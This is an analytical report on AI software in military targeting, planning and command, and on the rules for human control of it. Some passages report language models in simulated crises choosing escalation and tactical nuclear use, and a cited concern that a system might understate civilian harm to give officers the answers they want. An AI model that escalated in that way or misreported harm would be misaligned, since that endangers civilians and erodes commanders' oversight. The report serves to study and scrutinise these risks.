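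*Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers in the film in October. This may make more witnesses reluctant to come forward.

The insiders' accounts support the claim that human control has declined, but not the claim that it has ended, because even the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name had to approve it.

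### What a list leaves out

An officer who reviews a target list can find wrong entries by checking them, but checking the list does not reveal options that the software left out. If the software picks ten sites out of 200, the officer can examine those ten in an afternoon. To find a better site among the other 190, the officer would have to repeat the search that the software was meant to replace.

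The omission can matter legally. When attackers can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage, Additional Protocol I requires them to pick the one whose attack should endanger civilians least. Suppose a supply road crosses two bridges, one in a town and one in open country, and a program ranks the town bridge tenth and the other eleventh. A reviewer who gets only the top ten may check carefully and approve an attack on the town bridge without learning that a safer choice existed.

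A list can also leave out other times and places for a strike, or the option of not striking. The Where's Daddy? system alerted an officer that a listed man was at home. One of Abraham's sources said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because it was easier, and that the system was built to find people there. The officer could refuse the strike, but the alert didn't offer the option of waiting until the man was away from his family. Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that people working with such systems under time pressure typically favour action over inaction. A list that contains only attacks would strengthen that tendency.

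Ben Daniel points out that the law examines attacks one at a time, so a staff can judge each strike acceptable without anyone judging the total harm. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 15,000 deaths over 1,000 strikes.

Staffs that work without software also overlook possible targets, usually more than software does. Analysts who produced 50 targets a year must have missed many sites, including some that would have been safer to attack than those they chose. Software that scores thousands of sites could give an officer more options, provided the officer sees more than the top of the list.

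Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A program could show the entries just below the cut-off, rank the same targets by expected civilian harm, and always include waiting as an option. For weapon assignments, it could report how far a target's value would have to change before the recommendation changed. In the missile example, an officer would learn that firing both missiles at the launcher is the better plan only if the launcher is worth more than 12, and could ask who had set its value at 14.

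## Software that does the work of staff officers

Once there is a target list, most of the battle still has to be planned, including which units go where, in what order, who supplies them and what to do when the enemy responds. Commanders give most of this work to a staff, a group of officers who study the problem and propose plans, called courses of action. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* that AI was once used mainly for individual weapons, but recent wars have brought it into planning and command as well.

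### From a mission to an order

The US Army divides planning into seven steps. A staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, war-games them, compares them, asks the commander to approve one and writes the orders. For a hard problem, a headquarters may form a temporary planning team, which War on the Rocks describes as a mix of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other branches.

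The table applies the main steps to the corps in the earlier example, whose commander wants to cut off fuel to the enemy's tanks within a week.

| Step | What the staff does | What developers are trying to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Works out how much fuel the tanks hold, which roads supply them and what the corps lacks | Summarising reports and drafting the analysis |
| Developing courses of action | Drafts different plans, such as bombing the depots or ambushing the lorries | Generating and ranking plans |
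| War-gaming | Acts out each plan against an officer who plays the enemy | Building the simulation and playing the enemy |
| Comparison | Weighs speed, losses and civilian harm | Scoring each plan |
| Orders | Gives every unit its task | Turning the plan into text or commands |

War-gaming shows a staff why a plan works or fails, as well as whether it does. Suppose the corps plans to bomb the depots one by one. The officer playing the enemy scatters the remaining fuel among farmyards after the first strike, and the staff learns that it must hit every depot on the same night. If bad weather later grounds half the aircraft, officers who took part will know which parts of the plan no longer work.

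### How software produces a plan

Older planning programs rely on search. They generate many combinations of units and tasks, score each one and keep the best. As with matching missiles to targets, there are soon too many combinations to check, so programs examine only the promising ones. For example, 16 units that can each cross any of four bridges give about 4.3 billion combinations. Some programs learn which combinations are promising through reinforcement learning. They play thousands of simulated battles and shift towards the moves that scored well.

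A language model writes a plan the way it writes any text, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Given a mission, a list of units and some doctrine, it can produce a plausible plan in seconds without having simulated any battles. This process does not check facts such as whether a bridge can bear a tank, so developers connect the model to databases, route planners or simulators that can.

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and uses such tools on its own, reads the results and decides what to do next. Several agents can divide a job much as a staff does. In a design from the American contractor Booz Allen, a "commander" agent interprets an officer's question and assigns parts of it to subordinate agents. Each one looks up the relevant military procedure, runs the analysis tools it has or reports what is missing, and returns its result to be combined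 with the others. Users can inspect a log of every step.

A team of agents may be less independent than a team of people, because agents that all run on the same model may share the same mistake. When they do, their agreement is no better as evidence than the copied alerts in the sensor-fusion example.

The US Army's Command and General Staff College has compared a conventional staff with one that used AI agents for mission analysis. The experiment, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), also tested agents as substitutes for missing specialists. The agents worked quickly and wrote documents well but still needed human oversight.

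### COA-GPT, an early language-model planner

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes one of the first such planners in detail. Goecks and Waytowich built it at the US Army Research Laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model. In their test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The user enters the mission, a description of the four bridges, and a list of the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. One version also receives an image of the map. The system's instructions contain short extracts from army doctrine.

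COA-GPT returns a named plan with a summary of its strategy and one command for each friendly unit. Each command is either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The user can ask for changes in ordinary language before approving the plan.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

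The researchers compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the text-only version beat all the earlier programs without any human comments on its plans. The version with the map image roughly equalled them, and beat them after receiving human comments. The best version's average score was 3.4% below the expert's. The strongest earlier method needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario, while COA-GPT needed none. COA-GPT could also take in a new map or a different force without retraining.

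Whoever wrote the human comments deserves some credit for the improved score, because the comments contained substantial tactical decisions. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments for every plan. The first was an instruction for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scouts to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, which would advance on the enemy's artillery.

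COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the earlier programs or the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the others could change their orders throughout the battle. The scoring made the losses easy to overlook. If equal numbers of units cross, a plan that destroys 15 enemy units and loses eight gets the same score as one that destroys ten and loses three, though a commander might strongly prefer the second. The scoring also gave no points for seizing the objective, and the scenario contained no civilians.

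The test was also easier than a real battle in other ways. COA-GPT was given the position of every enemy unit, and the enemy followed a script, holding fixed positions at the crossings while its aviation flew a set patrol. The sample was also small. Each version produced five plans, and although Goecks and Waytowich simulated each one ten times, the game is so predictable that repeating a plan adds little information. The study shows that in early 2024 a general language model could write usable orders for a simple battle, but it is weak evidence about how such a model would do against an opponent who adapts.

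### The Air Force trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested planning tools in a series of trials named Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks building tools beside battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. The main published results are:

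| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Problems ranging from strikes to refuelling | Baseline | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors on par with people's, but some plans flawed |
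| DASH-3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked planning tasks | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in that time, by one officer's account | No figure |

The figures for the first trial come from an Air Force release quoted by Breaking Defense. Major General Robert Claude said the machine's plans in the second trial "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle. Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An officer who knows the weapon would catch this, but one in a hurry might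 notice only that the missile seemed suitable and the target was within range.

Claude's criticism is compatible with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, because people make such mistakes too. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* adds that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. The programmers had worked on the tools for only two weeks, so the errors are weak evidence of what a finished product could do.

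DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, of which 90 would be flawed if 70% were valid. The tools ranked their solutions, and a busy officer would probably read only the first few, so the share of valid solutions near the top matters much more than the share overall. The published results give only overall figures.

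Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH-3 evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", against 48% of the human plans. The organisers also saw no hallucinations, meaning invented facts or nonsensical answers.

The gap probably overstates the software's advantage in ordinary work. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described the conditions to Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The participants mostly knew air operations, but had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They were deliberately put under stress and given unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of briefing documents, which many could not keep in mind. The company that made the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets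 and reworked the written guidance so its software could use them. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, not the best human team.

Even so, officers in war often face the conditions Ohlund described: unfamiliar problems, too many documents and too little time. A program that stores the range of every missile would help them. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine plans "about 80% solutions" and valued them as a starting point.

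Writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. The May 2026 trial linked three of those steps. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one tool identified objects, another matched them with available forces and a third wrote courses of action. Different companies had built the tools, and Air Force software passed data between them.

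Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each of the three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 91% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, this falls to 34%. With 13 steps, only about two-thirds of plans would be free of errors even if each step were right 97% of the time. People could catch some mistakes by checking results between steps, but this would reduce the time saved.

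### Thunderforge and the Pentagon's agents

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant for the higher headquarters that plan whole campaigns, whereas the Air Force trials concern decisions that take minutes. In March 2025 the unit gave Scale AI, an American AI company, a contract to build a prototype using Microsoft's language models and Anduril's software for combining sensor data. The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Thunderforge's intended uses include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre of war and, according to Defense One (2025), strategic assessment. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate war games and refine proposed courses of action.

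Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in that year's Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which its headquarters faces a simulated enemy. Since then, the main performance claim has been that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster and did work at least as good as that of control groups. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the finding to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it.

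The 36% figure also appears in advertising for a Scale AI e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which applies it to planning as a whole. Mission analysis is only one part of planning. If it takes three hours out of ten, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by about 11%. The claim may be accurate, but without the original study, outsiders cannot judge how the testers measured quality.

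Other agent projects have followed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 included Agent Network, which is to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and Ender's Foundry, for AI-enabled simulation. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would bring agents closer to targeting. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes the work of technical experts during the war on Iran, who built the prototypes beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. Mistakes in planning transport are usually easier to reverse than mistakes in choosing targets.

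Agents can act as well as advise, so an armed force has to decide which systems they may enter and what they may change. The Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its people are comfortable with agents, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). If an agent may only read the target database and draft an order, an officer still makes the decision, but the same model with permission to send the order could leave the officer out.

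NATO planners have tried out Onebrief, a commercial planning tool, on unclassified scenarios (NATO Innovation Hub). NATO wanted to find out what it needs from digital planning tools.

### Chinese work on AI commanders

Chinese researchers have simulated the commander as well as the staff. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for large computer war games. It replaces the senior officer, who is rarely available for hundreds of simulated battles. The researchers could adjust its personality, and they limited its memory so that it would forget, as people do. The newspaper said that the program was confined to the laboratory and that China does not allow AI to command real forces.

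A Reuters investigation from October 2025 described a planning system at Xi'an Technological University built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The system's developers said it had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. The comparison is doubtful because it gives the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, and no staff plans that way. The speed also doesn't show how good the assessments were. Such projects show what Chinese researchers want to build, but they are not evidence that Chinese headquarters rely on these systems in operations.

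### Language models in simulated crises

A government might also ask a language model whether to threaten, attack or back down. Researchers have studied this by having models play governments in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day every country chose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They often entered arms races but rarely launched nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which suggests that such training matters. No people took part in the simulation, so the results could not show whether the models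 were more aggressive than human leaders.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of language models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts worked in teams, and the models simulated the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided at once or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members.

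The invented discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. In a staff built out of agents, a model that plays a cautious logistics officer, a bold operations officer and the enemy may therefore produce much the same opinion in all three roles.

Those models are now far out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, appeared in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no set end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

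In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which language models favoured escalation under time pressure. They warn that a system may recommend escalation because it improves the tactical position, and give too little weight to the political consequences. That risk would be greatest in a real crisis, when leaders have the least time to question the advice.

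The games may not show how a model would behave in such a crisis. A model playing a leader in a fictional nuclear confrontation may write what such stories usually contain, and might answer a real official's question more cautiously. Payne's models also played only against one another, so the games do not show what people would have done. None of the three studies measured how much a model's advice would influence a human leader. The studies do show that capable models can reason at length about deterrence and still choose nuclear weapons, and that the wording of the task can change the result. A government would therefore have to test its own system, with its own instructions, before relying on it.

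### What a viable plan is worth

In most of the trials, experts judge whether a plan could work. This helps to rule out plans that would fail whatever the enemy does, such as one that sends an aircraft beyond its fuel range. But a feasible plan can still lose, and experts can reject an unusual plan that would have won. Armies have little data on which plans win wars, since each war happens once and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out.

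The results of a simulation depend on how the simulated enemy behaves. Suppose a corps can either bomb the fuel depots or ambush the lorries. Bombing succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy leaves the fuel where it is, but only 30% of the time if the enemy disperses it after the first strike. The ambush succeeds 60% of the time in both cases. If q is the chance that the enemy disperses the fuel, bombing succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.5q, so it is the better plan only if q is below 0.4.

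A simulator with a scripted enemy that never moves its fuel will give bombing about an 80% chance of success. Running it 10,000 times makes that figure precise to within about one percentage point, but more runs can't show that the enemy should have had a 50% chance of moving its fuel. A staff that sees "80%, based on 10,000 simulations" may mistake this precision for knowledge of the enemy. An officer who has fought this enemy may have a better estimate of how likely it is to move its fuel than the simulator's designers.

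Software can also learn the wrong behavior from the way its developers reward it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system trained to make decisions that fit existing doctrine, which might do well in tests and then fail against an enemy whose irregular tactics the doctrine did not foresee. They add that a system might give officers the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Experts could miss this if they judge a plan partly by the estimates that come with it.

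The organisers of the Air Force trials have begun to set less clear-cut problems. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the July 2026 trial drew on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, and that its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement. Ohlund said the aim was to present problems with no perfect answer. The article includes no figures for speed or viability. An Air Force official also expects AI to transform war games in the coming years, according to Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*.

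A better test would put human staffs with and without the software against the same skilled opponents, who could adapt. It would run for days instead of an hour and include false reports, broken communications and civilians. Human planners should be tested as well, because they scored 48% in DASH-3 and armies have seldom measured how good their own plans are.

### What is left for the commander

A commander who uses such software still sets the goal, decides how many losses and how much civilian harm to accept, and chooses a plan or rejects them all. Ohlund says the aim is to give the right commander the best possible "menu of decisions". Commanders have always chosen from plans that others wrote, and a human staff can steer them too, for instance by presenting its preferred plan alongside two weak ones.

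Software may even widen the range of options a commander considers. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when a target needs investigating, a reconnaissance aircraft comes to mind first, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A tool that lists satellites, ships and cyber operations alongside aircraft would give the commander more real choice than most staffs can.

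Rosen and Anderson-Samways see the opposite risk, that these systems shape the decision before a person takes part in it. In their example, a target is about to move, and an analyst asks the system for options that use only the forces already nearby. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and provides a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a legal adviser then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape. This is a real decision, and the most important one morally, but it depends on the system's estimate of the harm and on the analyst's choice to consider only nearby forces.

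The risk grows when one system does several of the staff's jobs. Suppose it infers during mission analysis that the enemy can't move fuel at night. It then drafts a plan to bomb the depots over three nights, simulates an enemy that stays put after dark and ranks the plan first. The commander sees an analysis, a plan and a simulation that agree, but all three rest on the same untested assumption. In a human staff, a logistics officer who had moved fuel at night for years might have objected.

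Commanders can protect their part in the decision without giving up the software. They could write down their criteria before seeing any plan, have people or a different model play the enemy, and ask which assumption would change the ranking. In the fuel example, they would find that the ranking depends on whether the enemy disperses its fuel, which an intelligence officer could then investigate. Each of these steps takes up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

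The form of the orders also affects how much control a commander has. In Goecks and Waytowich's test, the game carried out an approved plan without anyone rewriting it as orders. One approval set 16 units in motion, and any unit told to move and fight chose its own targets along the way. Human crews would still make those later choices themselves, but uncrewed vehicles that obeyed the same command would be autonomous weapons, even though a commander had read and approved the plan.

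## What counts as human control, and which rules require it

A commander who approves a plan and lets uncrewed vehicles choose their own targets has made a real decision, but not about any particular target. Governments disagree on whether that is enough to count as human control. They use different phrases for the human role in an attack, and most of the detailed rules behind those phrases cover weapons but not the software that recommends targets.

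### Judgment, control and involvement

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

The main rival phrase is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting in 2013 and 42 states supported in September 2025. Britain's defence ministry has preferred "context-appropriate human involvement" since 2022. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles closely follow those the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Both sets apply to military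 AI in general, including decision-support software, but neither creates an approval process like the one in the directive for weapons.

A person can exercise judgment over an attack without controlling the weapon. A gunner who studies a target for an hour and then fires an unguided shell has used judgment, but cannot control the shell after firing. The reverse is also possible, as when a technician has a stop button and therefore some control, but cannot see the target and so lacks the information to judge it. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues that the international debate has concentrated on control and neglected judgment, by which she means assessing whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances.

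A vague word like "appropriate" is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a bomb dropped on a town require different amounts of human attention. But an official who wants less human involvement can call less involvement appropriate, and outsiders have no agreed standard for disputing it. "Meaningful" has the same weakness until someone lists what makes control meaningful.

### Five conditions

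Such a list would include at least five conditions, and an army could test each one:

| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person knows what the target is, what is near it, how old the information is and how the system tends to fail | Slip known false targets into an exercise and count how many the officers catch |
| Time | The person can examine the evidence before the decision falls due | Compare the time available with the time a careful review takes |
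| Authority to refuse | Orders allow a refusal, and refusing does not damage a career | Look at what happened to officers who refused |
| A means to stop | A control halts the attack up to a known point | Use it while the radio link is jammed |
| Responsibility afterwards | Records show who decided what, and on what information | Try to reconstruct a strike from last month |

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in June. The bill would require training that helps operators understand a system, information about how the system reaches its decisions, ways to intervene, manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system, and records of the operator's actions. Operators could report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal. The bill sets no minimum time for a decision and does not mention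 a right to refuse a particular target.

Responsibility is a poor substitute for the other four conditions. An army can always name an officer to answer for a strike, even if that officer could not have known the target was a school. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### Three officers

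Suppose an officer's screen shows only a map reference and a green light, which means that the software has identified a target as lawful. The officer can take all day to decide, can refuse, and can cancel the attack at any time before launch, but has no other information about the target. If 10 of every 100 green lights are wrong and the officer cautiously refuses 20, those refusals will on average cover two wrong targets and 18 right ones. Eight of the remaining 80 attacks will then be wrong, so the refusals reduce the number of attacks but leave the error rate at 10%.

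A second officer has the whole file, with recent images, the lawyer's note and an estimate of civilian harm, but has only five seconds, enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary speed. That may be enough if the officer has watched the fuel yard for an hour and only has to confirm that nobody has walked into it. If the file is new, the officer can do little more than trust it. It also matters what happens when the time runs out. The attack requires the officer's consent only if it is cancelled when the officer doesn't respond. If it goes ahead by default, the officer has only a veto, and people could die because a dropped headset kept the officer from using it.

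Suppose a commander never sees the target, but chooses a square of evacuated farmland, two kilometres on each side, and sends a weapon to search it for tanks for half an hour. Two civilian vehicles an hour still cross the square, and the weapon would mistake 2% of them for tanks. In half an hour it will meet about one, so the chance of a wrongful attack is about 2%. If the commander lets it search for a whole day, it will meet about 48, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises to 62%. Choosing the place and duration therefore gives the commander substantial control, provided that the commander knows how often civilians pass and how often the weapon errs.

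| Condition | Green light | Five seconds | Search within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | In the file, perhaps not in the officer's head | Of the area and the type of target |
| Time | Plenty, with nothing to examine | Enough for a simple question | Plenty before launch, perhaps none after |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, before launch |
| Means to stop | Until launch | Until launch, if the officer reacts in time | Only while the link works |
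| Responsibility | Clear on paper, unfair in practice | Fair if records show how little time there was | Clear for the limits, less so for each attack |

American policy would probably classify the green-light weapon and the five-second weapon as semi-autonomous, at least where the attack is cancelled if the operator does not respond, because an operator formally selects each target. It would classify the searching weapon as autonomous, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group" under the directive. Yet the searching weapon's commander may have exercised far more judgment than the officer with the green light.

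That does not make the search safer. Adding a photograph and a date to the green-light screen would fix much of what is wrong with it, but the commander's ignorance of what happens after launch is inherent in the method. If a tank crew climbs out and surrenders in the twentieth minute, the officer with the improved screen might see it, but the commander will not unless the weapon sends back pictures and somebody is watching them.

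### Where Directive 3000.09 applies

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons and regulates how the Pentagon approves them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before forces may use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. In this second review, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or requests further input. They also check that testing covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that a legal review is complete.

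Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. But a missile launcher that highlights possible targets for its crew is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's rules on testing, training and display design apply to it. If engineers move the same recognition program to a computer at headquarters, those rules no longer cover the program, although its mistakes could now affect every launcher in the army.

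Even for weapons, the directive does not spell out what evidence about the target a display must show. Operators must be able to understand what the system is doing and how to switch it on and off, so a weapon with a clear status indicator and a good off switch might satisfy much of the rules on displays.

The directive is more useful against the strong form of the decline in human control, in which people stop approving each attack. Connecting target-nomination software to a weapon and removing the approval step would make the weapon autonomous, and the directive requires senior review of such modifications unless an exemption or waiver applies. It offers no similar protection against the weak form, because an officer who gives each target less and less attention does not change the weapon's category.

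Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision aids. They want one named person to answer for each attack that relies on AI recommendations, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and records that let investigators trace how the software reached its output. These requirements would remove much of the time savings that make the software attractive. Armed forces might accept them for a planned strike on a building but resist them when the target is a missile launcher about to drive away.

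On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition corresponds to having a means of stopping the system and barely addresses judgment. Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

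A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by decision-support systems' recommendations. He also asked who was responsible for limiting civilian harm from both. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline fell in the first week of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

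### The Senate's draft rules

A defence secretary can rewrite the directive, but would need Congress to change any part of it that became law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of these provisions to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with large parts of Senator Kelly's bill added.

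The draft tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it fails. They must also receive enough data to monitor it, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The draft forbids using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it also forbids using them to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and to monitor or target individuals in the United States.

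O'Shaughnessy and Oyer probably overstate the effect of Kelly's provision when they write that it would block the removal of people from the steps leading to an attack. The Arms Control Association describes a draft that largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Kelly's own bill applies its design rules only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design". It would also permit a weapon that attacks without supervision if the Pentagon's chief tester certified it. That office may have too few staff for such work, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

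Kelly's bill covers decision aids somewhat more fully than the directive does. Its design rules apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to weapons, so they would cover a program that nominates targets, although only autonomous weapons would need a certificate before use. Its reporting system would also cover cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so it would record a bad recommendation even if an officer refused it. Such records would show how often human review catches mistakes. Few armies have published anything of the kind, and the bill provides for classified briefings to Congress, not for publication.

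None of this had become law by early December. A House Armed Services Committee draft included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add strong safeguards to the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The House and the Senate each released a version on 8 December but still had to settle the differences between them, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

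### Legal reviews and software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before using it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. States do not have to publish the results.

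Lawyers can argue either way about whether decision-support software needs the legal review that weapons get. A program that only makes recommendations injures nobody, and armies do not review maps or spreadsheets as weapons, although officers use both to choose targets. But scoring a whole population and bombing the homes of those above a cut-off, as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender, looks very much like a method of warfare, whoever signs the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory reviews of decision aids as a "means or method of warfare". A reasonable test would be whether the software normally shapes who or what an army attacks, which would cover a ranked target list but usually not a weather forecast.

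Such a review would differ from the review of a missile, whose accuracy and blast stay much the same whoever fires it. The effects of a ranking program depend on the cut-off, the age of the data and what its users check. Reviewers might approve a program used with a cut-off of 80 and a full examination of each file, but reject the same program used with a cut-off of 60 and only a check of the person's sex. They would therefore have to approve the procedures for using the software as well as the software itself, and a commander can change those procedures overnight.

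Updates cause a similar difficulty. The directive requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon when its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. If the same rule applied to decision aids, lowering a cut-off or using the system in a new country would require a new review. But developers improved the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles, so someone would have to decide when the many small changes added up to one that needed review.

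### Two discussions at the United Nations

Governments at the United Nations have also separated weapons from decision aids. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that states left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

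The international definition from September depends on whether a system can attack without human intervention, so it would include the weapon that searches the farmland. It would probably exclude the green-light system if the weapon cannot fire without the officer's approval, however little that officer knows. New rules based on this definition could therefore encourage armies to keep an approval button without encouraging them to inform the person who presses it.

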